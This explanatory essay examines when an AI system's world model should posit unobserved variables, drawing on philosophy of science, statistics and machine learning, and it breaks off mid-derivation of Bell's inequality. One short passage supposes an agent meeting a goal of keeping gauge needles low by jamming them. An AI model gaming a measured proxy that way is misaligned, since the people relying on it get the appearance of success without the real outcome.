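# When should an AI system introduce unobserved variables into its world model?

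## What is an unobserved variable, and what does a world model use one for?

An unobserved variable, or latent variable, is a quantity in a model whose value the model's user never observes directly. An observable is a variable whose value the user does observe directly, such as a sensor reading. Psychologists use intelligence to explain test scores, doctors use disease to explain symptoms, and physicists used molecules to explain the pressure of gases long before anyone could see one.

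The same choice of variables arises in artificial intelligence (AI), because many AI systems contain a world model, the part of the system that represents how its environment works and predicts what will happen. The idea goes back at least to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world in their minds and try out actions on them before acting. The term is now used for very different kinds of software, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. A common definition, given in the survey *World Models* (2026), is an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and how the change depends on an agent's actions. World models use latents because sensors rarely measure everything relevant to these predictions.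 Philosophers of science, statisticians and AI researchers have mostly worked separately on when a system should add a latent and what would justify it.

### Four gauges and a load

Suppose an agent supervises a machine by watching four gauges, each of which reads "high" or "low". The agent never sees the machine's internal load, which is heavy half the time and light otherwise. Each gauge has a 90% chance of reading "high" when the load is heavy and a 10% chance when it is light. The gauges' errors are independent of one another.

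The four readings are observables and the load is a latent variable. Whether the load is latent depends more on the observer's equipment than on the load itself. The load would become an observable if a technician fitted a scale under it. In *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social Sciences*, Bollen (2002) defines a latent variable as one for which the data at hand contain no values, and notes that temperature was latent until accurate thermometers existed.

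A generative model describes how latents produce observables, using a joint probability distribution over both. Here, the model first draws the load L, then draws each gauge reading G given L.

P(L, G1, G2, G3, G4) = P(L) × P(G1 | L) × P(G2 | L) × P(G3 | L) × P(G4 | L)

The agent can also run the model backwards, using Bayes' rule to infer the load from the readings. One high reading raises the probability of a heavy load from 50% to 90%. Three high readings and one low reading raise it to about 99%, and two of each leave it at 50%. Machine learning uses the same two calculations on a larger scale. The textbook *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) combines a joint distribution over observed and latent variables with an "encoder", a neural network that estimates the latent variables from the data. It uses an encoder because the exact backward calculation is usually intractable.

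A world model also includes time and action. In the standard formal version, the environment has a hidden state, the agent acts, the state changes, and the agent receives a partial observation, which it uses to update its belief about the state. If the load on the machine changes only once a day, readings from an hour ago are still evidence about the current load, so an agent that updates its earlier belief will estimate the load better than one that uses only the current readings. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) requires, as part of its definition, that the latent state summarise more than the current observation, change in a way that helps prediction, and reflect the consequences of actions.

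An ontology is the set of variables and kinds of thing that a model uses to describe the world. This agent's ontology consists of four readings and a load.

The two gauges are correlated. If the first points to high, the second does so with probability 82%, compared with 18% if the first points to low. But once the agent knows that the load is heavy, the second gauge points to high with probability 90% whatever the first one shows. The gauges are conditionally independent given the load, or, in an older phrase that the encyclopedia article *Causal Models* (2018) takes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, the load "screens off" one gauge from the other. A variable that, like the load, influences several others and so makes them correlated is called their common cause.

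Entropy measures uncertainty as the average number of bits needed to state a variable's value, and it is zero when the value is certain. The load has an entropy of 1 bit before the agent looks at any gauges, about 0.47 bits on average after it looks at one, and about 0.08 bits after it looks at all four.

Intervening on a variable means setting it from outside instead of watching it change. *Causal Models* gives the example of a gas grill, where the knob and the igniter normally determine the flame. Someone who pours kerosene on the grill and lights it sets the flame directly, which affects how the meat cooks but doesn't move the knob. On the machine, seeing the first needle at high raises the probability that the second is high from 50% to 82%, but pushing the first needle to high with a finger leaves that probability at 50%. Swapping a heavy load for a light one changes the probabilities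 for all four gauges at once.

### Summaries and hidden causes

The agent might instead use the average of the four readings as its extra variable, or equivalently the number of gauges that point to high. No dial displays that number, but it is useful because in this example it carries all the information about the load that the four readings contain. The agent can compute it exactly from the readings, but it can't always determine the load from them, since two high and two low readings fit a heavy load and a light one equally well. Some authors reserve the word "latent" for variables like the load. Bollen cites the psychologist Peter Bentler's definition, under which a variable in a system of linear equations is latent only if the equations can't be rearranged to express it through observed variables alone.

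*On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables* (MacCorquodale and Meehl, 1948) distinguishes two kinds of unobserved variable in psychology, those that summarise relations between measurements and those that refer to supposed entities. In its example from physics, the electrical resistance of a wire summarises how many amperes a given voltage will produce, so statements about resistance are true whenever the measured relations hold. Summaries are also somewhat arbitrary. The behaviourist Clark Hull had defined "habit strength" as a product of four functions of measured quantities, and MacCorquodale and Meehl counted fifteen equivalent ways of grouping the terms into named variables. An electron, however, is supposedly an entity, and when a theory posits an entity, "the theory could be false even if the empirical relations hold." For example, one can derive the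 law relating a gas's pressure to its volume from the assumption that gases consist of small colliding particles, but one cannot derive the particles from the law.

The direction of influence also differs. Time spent with friends, family and colleagues adds up to time spent with other people, so increasing any one of them increases the total. Bollen calls such observables causal indicators. Scores on several tests of quantitative reasoning are effect indicators, because reasoning ability influences the scores. Similarly, the load influences the readings, so pushing a needle with a finger changes the average reading but not the load.

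In practice, the boundary between an unobserved variable and a function of the observables can blur. With a hundred gauges as good as these four, the load would have almost no entropy given the readings. It would then be very nearly a function of the observables, though it would still be their cause. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses entropy in this way, to measure how close one variable is to being a function of another.

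AI research uses the word "latent" both for an estimate and for the thing estimated. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) defines a latent world model as an encoder, which computes an internal vector from past observations and actions, together with a learned rule for how that vector evolves. The vector is meant to estimate the environment's unobserved state, but it can differ from that state.

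### Computing with a latent, believing in it, caring about it

"Introducing" a load into the agent's model can mean that the agent computes with it. The load is then an intermediate number in a calculation, and the agent keeps it as long as the forecasts are accurate. It can also mean that the agent believes the load exists, so it should expect to find something if it opens the machine, and should expect a newly installed fifth gauge to move with the other four. Or it can mean that the agent cares about the load, because its goal is to keep the load light.

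Researchers disagree about whether one can compute with a latent variable without believing it is real. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues that the models of modern test theory make consistent sense only if their latents are real. Bollen would leave the question open and thinks it may have no answer. For an agent that only forecasts the four existing gauges, the answer makes little difference. It matters once somebody opens the machine, because a latent treated only as a calculating device implies nothing about what is inside.

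An agent that cares about an unobserved variable, and doesn't just compute with it or believe in it, has a goal that depends on that variable. If the agent's goal is only to keep four needles at low, it can succeed by jamming the needles. Jamming them doesn't help if its goal is to keep the load light, but the load is a variable that the agent never observes and might one day replace with others. The agent would then have to find what in its new ontology corresponds to a concept in the old one, which is the problem of ontology identification.

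### Written in by hand, or formed in training

An engineer who knows the machine can add the load to the model as a node labeled "load", with arrows to the four gauges. Software then only has to learn the probabilities. The textbook chapter *Learning Belief Networks* treats this as one of the easier cases, since the structure is given and one variable has no column in the data. In the hardest case, nobody knows which variables belong in the model, so the learner has to invent them, and the variables it invents don't come with an intended meaning as the engineer's do.

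Neural networks can form unobserved variables without being instructed to. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) discusses a well-known case from 2017, in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. The input did not include the reviewer's mood as a variable, and the task did not mention it, but a single neuron came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, accurately enough to match the best sentiment classifiers of the time. When the researchers held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, the network wrote positive text.

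Li and colleagues use the case to set conditions for a network to have a non-trivial world model. Some simple function, such as a weighted sum, must recover the variable from the network's internal activity. The model counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers the variable from the raw input, as "emergent" only if none recovers it from the output, and as "causal" if the variable helps determine some aspect of the output. The "learned" condition is stricter than it looks. A network that receives the four gauge readings at one moment and forms an internal estimate of the load would fail it, because a weighted sum of the readings already gives the logarithm of the odds of a heavy load.

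Many current systems fall between the two cases. Their designers include a latent state and specify how predictions depend on it, but training determines what the state represents.

### What could justify a latent

One possible reason to add an unobserved variable is better prediction. If the gauges had continuous scales, their readings would cluster around two values, one for each load, and a single bell curve would fit them badly. Adding an unobserved two-valued variable turns the model into a mixture of two bell curves, which fits well. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* notes more generally that unobserved variables let a model with simple parts describe very complicated data.

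An unobserved variable can also make a model simpler. A full table of probabilities for four high-or-low gauges needs 15 independent numbers. The model with the load needs 9, one for the load and two for each gauge. With ten gauges, the table needs 1,023 and the model with the load needs 21. *Learning Belief Networks* gives a smaller example with two causes and two effects, where adding a hidden variable between them cuts the number of parameters from 14 to 10. A model with fewer parameters is less likely to fit chance patterns in the data. The tutorial *Training Latent Variable Models with Auto-encoding Variational Bayes* (2022) also lists economy and compression among the reasons for using latent variables, along with the fact that some parts of the process are hidden.

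A latent can also be worth including because it lets the model predict the effects of interventions correctly. A model without the load could have arrows from the first gauge to the other three, and among those three, and reproduce every correlation exactly. But it would wrongly predict that pushing the first needle to high makes the second gauge likely to rise. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* says a world model should predict how the environment changes under intervention as well as how observations vary together.

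A fourth reason to introduce a latent variable is agreement with other agents. If a second agent also has the variable, or can work it out from its own latents, the two can communicate about something that neither observes. The fifth reason is relevance to goals, since an agent may need a variable because someone's instructions refer to it.

A latent can have one of these warrants without the others. Given enough data, the 15-number table predicts the gauges exactly as well as the model with the load, so including the load makes the model simpler but doesn't improve its predictions. Two agents can also make the same predictions without being able to translate each other's latents. Suppose a second agent divides heavy loads into those with an odd number of crates and those with an even number, though no gauge responds to the difference. Its forecasts are identical to the first agent's, and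 it can translate its variable into the first agent's "heavy", but the first agent cannot translate back. Wentworth and Lorell ask when translation is guaranteed between two agents that share all their predictions about the observables but have different latents. A latent can also matter to someone's goals without improving predictions. The owner may care a great deal whether a load is medicine or gravel, even though loads of the same weight move the needles alike.

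In experiments, trained systems have also succeeded at tasks without predicting accurately. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three kinds of world model on simple simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart. They had each model predict its latent states under a recorded sequence of actions, then compared these forecasts with the latent states the model inferred from what actually happened. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which learn from reward, could score well on a task even when their forecasts went wrong within a few steps. In a version of TD-MPC2 that its developers had trained on 30 tasks, reward and forecast accuracy were uncorrelated across tasks.

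The tasks are deliberately easy, so they serve as counterexamples and do not measure how common the failure is. In a further test, the researchers removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that predict reward, estimate long-run value and propose actions, and planned with its latent dynamics alone. Performance held up where those dynamics were accurate, but it dropped sharply on the pole and pendulum tasks with camera images as input, where the forecasts were close to worthless. This suggests that the other parts of the system had been compensating for a poor model of the world.

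## Can a predictor do without unobserved variables?

Better prediction is one possible reason to add a latent variable to a model, but an old argument in the philosophy of science concludes that no predictor ever needs one. A predictor forecasts some observables from others. If a latent variable reliably links the two sets, then the first set already determines the forecasts, and a rule that connects them directly would make the same forecasts.

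### The theoretician's dilemma

The philosopher Carl Hempel set out this argument in *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958) in order to answer it. He divides the vocabulary of a science into observational terms, which people can apply by looking or measuring, and theoretical terms such as "magnetic field" or "libido", which purport to refer to things that nobody observes directly. Rules that use theoretical terms are often better than rules that don't. "Wood floats on water and iron sinks" covers only two materials and one liquid, and it has exceptions, since some woods sink and a hollow iron ball can float. A better rule is that a solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity (weight divided by volume) is lower than the liquid's.

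But the better rule doesn't need the new term, because we can compare the two ratios of weight to volume directly. Behaviourist psychologists thought they didn't need inner states either. Clark Hull asked why, if a secure chain of equations links observable conditions to observable results, anyone should "use several equations where one would do". B. F. Skinner argued that if a stimulus lawfully determines an inner state, which lawfully determines a response, then the stimulus lawfully determines the response, and researchers can avoid "many tiresome and exhausting digressions" by studying that relation directly.

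Hempel turned these complaints into a dilemma. The purpose of a theory's terms is to establish definite connections among observables. If the terms don't do this, they are unnecessary. If they do, a law that links the observables directly could replace them, so they are also unnecessary.

The weak point is the claim that such a law is always available. Specific gravity is easy to remove because it has an explicit definition in measured quantities. Most theoretical terms have only a partial interpretation, meaning that some sentences connect them to observations but none defines them fully. An electric field, for example, has observable effects only where there is a suitable detector. A defender of the dilemma therefore has to show how to remove terms that lack a full definition in measured quantities.

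### Craig's theorem and Ramsey sentences

If a theory lets someone deduce an observable result from observable data, then it implies the sentence "if these data, then this result", which contains no theoretical terms. The set of all purely observational sentences that the theory implies therefore supports the same deductions from data to results as the theory does.

The set of a theory's observational theorems is infinite and has no obvious order. In 1953 the logician William Craig proved that it can be turned into a formal system with its own axioms. The proof holds for any theory whose terms, axioms and rules of proof a mechanical procedure can recognise, which includes practically every formalised theory. The method runs through the proofs of the original theory, lists the observational theorems, and makes them the axioms of the new system. The usual textbook version writes the hundredth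 theorem on the list as a conjunction of a hundred copies of itself, so anyone can check a supposed axiom by counting the copies and running the list that far.

The new system, however, does not organise the observational theorems. Axioms are normally a short list from which the other theorems follow, but here every observational theorem is an axiom in some form. The list is infinite even when a few observational axioms would have been enough, and for some theories no finite list exists. Craig wrote that such axioms "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight".

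Frank Ramsey had proposed a more compact replacement in 1929. It replaces each theoretical term with a variable and puts "there is something such that" in front. A Ramsey sentence for the machine with four gauges would begin "there is some property such that each gauge usually points to high when the machine has it and to low when the machine lacks it". This sentence has the same observational consequences as the original theory, and it is finite if the theory is. But as Hempel points out, it avoids hypothetical entities "only in letter", because it drops the word "load" but still claims that something plays the load's role.

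Ramsey's method also removes theoretical terms only as a group. *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'* (Psillos, 2000) introduces a 1959 lecture in which Carnap considered a statement about yesterday's temperature in Santa Barbara. Replacing "temperature" with "a quantity" gives "There is a quantity whose value in Santa Barbara yesterday was so many degrees," which conveys nothing about temperature in particular. To identify temperature, the sentence has to include all the laws that connect it with other quantities and with thermometers. Carnap divided a theory into its Ramsey sentence, which states the facts, and a second sentence, which fixes the meaning of the theoretical terms by stipulating that they refer to whatever plays the roles described, if anything does.

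### White phosphorus

Hempel's reply to the dilemma is that scientists use theories for induction as well as deduction. The example is a deliberately simple theory with two theoretical terms, "white phosphorus" and "has an ignition temperature of 30 °C". White phosphorus smells like garlic, dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether, and burns the skin. It also has an ignition temperature of 30 °C, and anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame in air warmer than 30 °C. With P for white phosphorus, I for the ignition temperature, F for bursting into flame and G, T, V, E and S for the five signs, the theory consists of seven conditionals that hold for every object:

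P → G, P → T, P → V, P → E, P → S, P → I, I → F

This theory has no observational consequences except truths of logic. It lists signs that all white phosphorus must have, but no combination of signs that is enough to show that something is white phosphorus. If nothing were white phosphorus and nothing had that ignition temperature, all seven conditionals would hold whatever the objects smelled like and whether or not they burned. Craig's method therefore produces a system with no empirical content.

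Yet a chemist can use the theory to predict that a sample with all five signs will burst into flame in warm air. Each sign also occurs in substances that lack some of the others, so a sample with all five is probably white phosphorus. If the chemist accepts that hypothesis, the prediction follows, because white phosphorus ignites at 30 °C. The step from the five signs to white phosphorus is inductive, and the Craig system offers no substitute for it. Ramsey's sentence is just as empty here, because properties that no object has satisfy it trivially. Hempel concludes that the dilemma rests on the false premise that theories serve only to connect observations deductively. Scientists also want theories to support induction, to be economical and to suggest further research.

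The argument from induction is weaker against a predictor that works with probabilities. Suppose that one sample in a thousand is white phosphorus, and that every such sample has all five signs and bursts into flame in warm air. Suppose also that each sign occurs independently in 10% of other samples, none of which burst into flame. A sample with all five signs is then white phosphorus with probability 99%, so it will burst into flame with the same probability. Summing over whether the sample is white phosphorus removes that variable from the model and leaves a joint distribution over the six observables, which still gives 99%. This distribution keeps every correlation among the observables, including the inductive connection that Craig's system loses by keeping only what follows with certainty. For a probabilistic predictor, Hempel's case for theoretical terms therefore rests on economy,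 fruitfulness, and how the predictor could acquire the right distribution.

### A source with one bit of memory

The savings from a single unobserved variable can be very large when observations arrive in sequence. The most direct way to predict a sequence without unobserved variables is to look at a fixed number of the most recent symbols and forecast the next one from what has followed the same symbols before. Statisticians call this a Markov model, and its order is the number of symbols it uses.

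*Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* describes a source that no such model can capture, called the even process. The source flips a fair coin, emits either a single 0 or a pair of 1s, then flips again, so runs of 1s between 0s always have even length. It has two states. In the "even" state, between flips, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the "odd" state, halfway through a pair, the next symbol is always 1.

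A predictor with a window of three symbols often does as well as possible. If it sees 0, 1, 1, the run of 1s is even so far and the next symbol is a coin flip. If it sees 0, 0, 1, the next symbol must be 1. But if it sees 1, 1, 1, the run may have started three symbols ago or earlier, and its length so far is equally likely to be odd or even. Its best forecast is then a 75% chance of another 1, although the true chance is either 50% or 100%.

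A longer window only makes the problem rarer. Ten symbols in a row are all 1s about 3% of the time, and twenty in a row about 0.1%. The average loss halves with every two symbols added to the window but never reaches zero. The table of forecasts also grows with the window. The source can produce 232 different strings of ten symbols, so a ten-symbol model needs 232 rows, and its forecast in the all-1s row is still wrong.

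A predictor with one extra bit of memory doesn't need a window of past symbols. It sets the bit to "even" whenever a 0 arrives and flips it whenever a 1 arrives. After the first 0, it predicts as well as any predictor can. The remaining uncertainty averages two-thirds of a bit per symbol, because the next symbol is uncertain only in the even state, where 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the source is in that state two-thirds of the time.

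No sensor displays this bit, but unlike the load on the machine, it can be computed exactly from past symbols after the first 0. It is therefore a summary in the sense that MacCorquodale and Meehl gave to habit strength, although the history it summarises has unlimited length. The even process shows that a good predictor may have to store information from one step to the next, but this is no reason for the predictor to assume that something unobserved produces the symbols.

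### Forecasts in place of hidden states

Littman, Sutton and Singh (2001) showed in *Predictive Representations of State* that an agent can always replace a finite set of hidden states with predictions about observables. They call a sequence of actions and observations a test, and the prediction for a test is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation is a set of tests whose current predictions determine the prediction for every other test.

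One forecast is enough for the even process. Let p be the probability that the next symbol is 1. From either state, the chance that the next two symbols are both 1 is exactly one half. When a 1 arrives, the chance of another is therefore one half divided by the old forecast:

new p = 1 / (2 × old p)

When a 0 arrives, p, the predicted probability that the next symbol is 1, becomes 50%. With each 1 that follows, p alternates between 100% and 50%. This rule refers only to future symbols, but the two values of p match the two values of the hidden bit.

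The general theorem is that if a model with n hidden states describes an environment, so does a predictive state representation with at most n tests. The proof lists each test's chance of success from each hidden state. Each test's list has n entries, so at most n of the lists can be linearly independent, and every other list is a weighted sum of those. The agent's probability for a test is the average of the entries in that test's list, weighted by how likely the agent considers each hidden state. The same weighted sums therefore hold for the agent's probabilities, so it can store at most n forecasts instead of n beliefs about hidden states.

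Littman and colleagues illustrate the result with an agent that moves among five positions in a row. A "float" action moves the agent one step left or right at random, and a "reset" action sends it to the right-hand end. The sensor reads 1 when the agent resets while already at that end, and 0 otherwise. The chance that a reset will produce a 1 falls from 100% just after a reset towards 20% as the agent keeps floating. No fixed window of recent history predicts this chance perfectly, because a long enough series of floats pushes the last reset out of the window. Five forecasts can predict it perfectly using the theorem's weighted sums. Two forecasts would carry enough information, but the agent would need a more complicated rule to update them.

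Forecasts can describe some systems that no model with finitely many hidden states can reproduce. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) cites one that three forecasts capture exactly. This is possible because the weights that combine forecasts, unlike the probabilities in a hidden-state model, can be negative.

In a related idea from physics, *Computational Mechanics* puts two histories in the same "causal state" if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. Once a 0 has appeared, the even process has two causal states, one for an even number of 1s since the last 0 and one for an odd number. In *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020), a learning algorithm recovered both states from data, along with a temporary third state for histories consisting only of 1s.

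Given the causal state, the past and the future are independent, just as the gauges are independent given the load, so the causal state predicts the future as well as the complete history does. Any other way of grouping histories that predicts equally well subdivides the causal states, so they are the smallest summary of the past that keeps all of its predictive information. "Causal" here means little more than that one kind of event regularly follows another. Causal states come from passive observation, so they may not predict the effects of interventions.

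But even the smallest summary can be infinite. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* describes a source with three hidden states in which a 1 reveals the current state but a 0 usually doesn't. After n zeros in a row since the last 1, the chance that the next symbol is 1 is n / (2(n + 1)), which goes 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, approaching one half without reaching it. Each number of zeros gives a different forecast, so the source has infinitely many causal states. As with Craig's axioms, a small model with unobserved parts becomes an infinite list when it is restated using only observables. A predictive state representation avoids the infinite list in this case because it needs at most three forecasts, each of which can take infinitely many values.

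### What a finite learner gains

These results show that a predictor can express its forecasts without unobserved variables, but not that it could have learned them that way. Craig's method requires the complete theory as input, including its theoretical terms. The proof about predictive state representations starts from a finished model with hidden states, and the definition of causal states takes the probabilities of all futures as given. A real learner has to work from limited observations with limited computing power.

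Forecasts have one advantage over hidden states in learning. Hidden states start out interchangeable, and the usual algorithms for learning them often settle on poor solutions unless they start close to a good one. Littman and colleagues hoped that states defined by observable quantities would be easier to learn, but left the question open. *Practical Learning of Predictive State Representations* (2017) says a key benefit of this approach is that it allows efficient algorithms that reliably converge to the best solution.

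Fixed windows also do better than the even process might suggest. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) proved in *Prediction with a Short Memory* that for any source with n hidden states, a window of (log n)/ε symbols brings the average error within ε of the best possible predictor's, no matter how long the source's dependencies are. This is because each symbol the predictor forecasts badly gives information about the hidden state, and there are only log n bits to learn.

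The window may still be impractically long. For 1,024 hidden states and an error of 0.1 bits per symbol, the guarantee requires a window of 100 symbols. A full table for 100 binary symbols has about 10^30 rows, while the hidden-state model has about a million parameters. The amount of data needed also grows exponentially with the window's length. Under a standard kind of computational hardness assumption, Sharan and colleagues showed that no efficient algorithm can predict some sources with much less data, even if it uses hidden states. A predictor with a low average error can also fail in the cases that matter most. The ten-symbol window is right about the even process 97% of the time, but it doesn't help someone who needs a forecast in the middle of a long run. Sharan and colleagues make a similar point about stories, whose main message doesn't lie in any short passage.

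Assuming that hidden states exist helps a predictor a great deal when there are few of them. Han, Jiang and Wu (2024), in *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory*, studied how fast prediction error falls as the number of observed symbols, n, grows. The best earlier guarantee, which relied on windows, was an error of order 1/log n. Han and colleagues averaged over possible sequences of hidden states to reach an error of order (log n)/n, and proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For a million symbols, ignoring constants, the two errors are about 0.07 and 0.00001. With many hidden states, the averaging takes too long, so their efficient algorithm uses windows and has the slower rate.

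Their predictor does not need to identify the correct hidden-state model, and the data may not determine it. Han and colleagues give the example of a source that changes state extremely slowly. Its next symbol is easy to predict, but nobody could estimate how often it changes state. A learner can therefore benefit from computing with latent variables without good evidence for any particular ones.

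All of these comparisons assume a fixed list of observables, but scientists rarely work with one. Hempel notes that a scientist who posits an entity expects to find more symptoms of it than those already known. If a technician adds a fifth gauge to the machine, a predictor that relies on a table of the first four has to learn 16 new numbers, one for each pattern of the old readings, while a model that includes the load has to learn two.

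## When do observations call for an unobserved cause?

When two quantities vary together and neither seems to influence the other, scientists usually look for something that influences both. *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?* (Suppes and Zanotti, 1981) gives two examples. A meteorologist who sees air pressure and temperature fall together looks for a cause in the dynamics of the atmosphere, and a doctor whose patients tend to have fevers and headaches together looks for a disease.

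Hans Reichenbach made this habit into a principle in *The Direction of Time* (1956). If A and B happen together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, then they have a common cause C. A and B are independent when C is present and also when it is absent, and C makes each of them more likely. These conditions determine how much correlation the common cause produces:

P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B) = P(C) × P(not C) × [P(A | C) − P(A | not C)] × [P(B | C) − P(B | not C)]

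For two of the gauges on the machine, each bracket is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the load is heavy half the time, so the right-hand side is 0.16. Both gauges point to high 41% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent. The difference is also 0.16, so the load accounts for the whole correlation.

Suppes (1988), in *Probabilistic Causality in Space and Time*, sums up the principle as "find a common cause". The principle has exceptions. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain both rose over the past two centuries, so the two are correlated. The philosopher Elliott Sober, who devised the example, points out that each could have risen for its own local reasons. An agent can also create a correlation by recording only some of its observations. Suppose two gauges are independent and each reads high half the time, but the agent logs only the moments when at least one reads high.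 In the log, whenever one gauge reads low, the other reads high.

### A latent that always exists

Suppes and Zanotti proved that, for a set of two-valued observables, there is a latent variable conditional on which they are independent of one another if and only if they have a joint probability distribution, meaning a single consistent assignment of probabilities to every combination of their values.

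Half of the proof is immediate, because averaging over the values of such a latent gives a joint distribution. For the other half, Suppes and Zanotti build the latent out of the observables. With four gauges, the latent has 16 values, one for each pattern of readings. It takes the value "high, high, low, high" exactly when the gauges show that pattern. The latent's value determines all four readings, so once it is known, one reading adds no information about another. The gauges are therefore independent given the latent.

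This latent only copies the data. Its entropy is 2.8 bits, compared with 1 bit for the load, and describing it takes 15 numbers, as many as the full table of probabilities. It makes no predictions about a fifth gauge or about what a technician would find inside the machine. Suppes and Zanotti acknowledge that its "artificial character" severely limits its scientific interest. In *A Collection of Probabilistic Hidden-Variable Theorems and Counterexamples*, Suppes, de Barros and Oas (1996) also state the theorem for continuous observables and call the construction "purely mathematical". So the fact that some latent would make an agent's observables independent is not, by itself, a reason to add one.

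An agent that reads all its sensors at the same moments always meets the theorem's condition, because the frequencies in its log are themselves a joint distribution. The condition can fail only if the agent never observes all the variables together. Suppes and colleagues give an example with three two-valued variables in which every pair has a correlation of −0.5. The variables could be three dials that an agent can read only two at a time. A correlation of −0.5 means that each pair disagrees 75% of the time, so on average 2.25 of the three pairs would have to disagree. But at most two pairs can disagree at once, because each dial has only two values. No joint distribution fits these results, so no latent variable does either. The dials can't have had readings that were independent of which pair the agent chose to look at.

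Checking small groups of variables isn't enough to rule out this kind of failure. Suppes describes a case, from a 1982 paper by Garg and Mermin, in which every pair among five two-valued variables has a correlation of −1/3. Any four of the variables could have a joint distribution with these correlations, but all five could not. The correlations require about 6.7 of the ten pairs to have different values on average, and at most six pairs can differ at once.

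Similar problems arise outside physics. Suppes gives an example from educational testing: researchers want to compare a pupil's score on a test with the score the same pupil would get after a practice test, but they can't directly collect data on the two together. Psychologists also use the condition to work out which inputs to a system affect which outputs. Kujala treats this question as equivalent to whether a certain set of variables has a joint distribution. When the inputs and outputs have finitely many values, one can check this by solving a system of linear equations and inequalities.

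A variable can make observables independent without being a cause in the ordinary sense, even when it isn't a copy of the data. Suppes discusses epidemic models in which each person's chance of infection depends on their distance from the source, and infections are independent once those distances are known. Few people would say that distance causes disease. Suppes expects a fuller model to show that distance stands in for something else, much as a doctor who has found a bacterium can still ask how it damages cells.

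### Restrictions that make the claim testable

The claim that observables share a latent can be wrong only if it restricts the latent. One such restriction is that the latent affects two gauges equally, so that both have the same expected reading, m, for each value of the latent. Since the gauges are independent given the latent, their covariance equals the variance of m, which can't be negative. Two negatively correlated gauges therefore can't share such a latent. Suppes reports a theorem from earlier work with Zanotti that such a latent does exist if the gauges are two-valued, show "high, low" as often as "low, high", and have a zero or positive correlation.

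Test designers usually assume that an ability is a single quantity and that having more of it never lowers the chance of a correct answer. Paul Holland and Paul Rosenbaum proved in 1986 that if these assumptions and conditional independence hold, answers to different questions can't be negatively correlated, even within a group of people selected by their answers to other questions. If gauges 1 and 2 on the machine were negatively correlated on the occasions when gauge 3 read high and gauge 4 read low, the agent could reject any explanation in which a single load pushes all four needles the same way.

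Limiting the latent variable to two values also restricts which probability tables the model can fit, but only if there are enough gauges. With two binary gauges, the limit excludes no tables, because the latent can copy gauge 1, and the gauges are then independent given the latent. With three, the full probability table and the model with a two-valued latent each have seven free parameters. With four, the table has 15 and the model has nine, so most tables don't fit the model.

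A well-known test uses only the correlations among four observables. Suppose the gauges differ in quality, and match the load 95%, 90%, 85% and 80% of the time. If we score high and heavy as +1, and low and light as −1, their correlations with the load are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Statisticians call these numbers loadings. Because the gauges are independent given the load, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings:

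| Pair | Correlation | Remaining pair | Correlation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.72 | 3 and 4 | 0.42 | 0.3024 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.63 | 2 and 4 | 0.48 | 0.3024 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.54 | 2 and 3 | 0.56 | 0.3024 |

The three products are equal whatever the loadings are, because each multiplies all four together. The equality holds for any single latent that affects each observable linearly, including continuous latents and observables. In the early twentieth century, Charles Spearman used equalities of this kind, known as tetrads, to argue that one general factor underlies people's scores on many mental tests.

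Suppose instead that the correlation between gauges 1 and 2 were 0.80, with the others unchanged. Its product with the correlation between gauges 3 and 4 would be 0.336, and the single-latent model would no longer fit. But the failed test wouldn't reveal what was wrong. Gauges 1 and 2 might share a loose bracket that makes their errors similar. Or there might be two latents with a correlation of about 0.95, one affecting gauges 1 and 2 and the other affecting gauges 3 and 4. (Models with several latents also have the problem that one can rotate the latents into new combinations that fit equally well.)

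Random variation also complicates the test. If the single-latent model is correct and the agent has 1,000 sets of readings, the difference between two of the products has a standard error of about 0.017. A difference of 0.034 is twice that, so it would be suggestive but not conclusive evidence against the model.

The tetrads would also hold if one of the gauges were the common cause of the other three. But if gauge 1 were that cause, the correlation between gauges 2 and 3 would be the product of their correlations with gauge 1, 0.72 × 0.63, or about 0.45. The actual correlation is 0.56. The other gauges fail the same check, so if the four have one common cause, the agent doesn't observe it.

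### Correlations that no latent of the required kind can explain

The physicist John Bell derived a test of this kind for pairs of particles. In the standard version, a source sends one particle to each of two distant detectors. The left detector has two possible settings, A and A′, and the right has B and B′. Each measurement gives +1 or −1. The results on the two sides are correlated, and the natural explanation is that each pair leaves the source with a hidden property that determines the results, or at least their probabilities.

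Suppes and colleagues state three conditions on this latent. The two results must be independent once the latent is known, the result on one side must not depend on the setting on the other side, and the latent must not depend on how the experimenters choose the settings. If a latent meets these conditions, the results for all four settings have a joint distribution, even though the experimenters can use only one setting on each side at a time.

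A joint distribution limits the possible correlations. Write A, A′, B and B′ for the results at the four settings, and consider the quantity

AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

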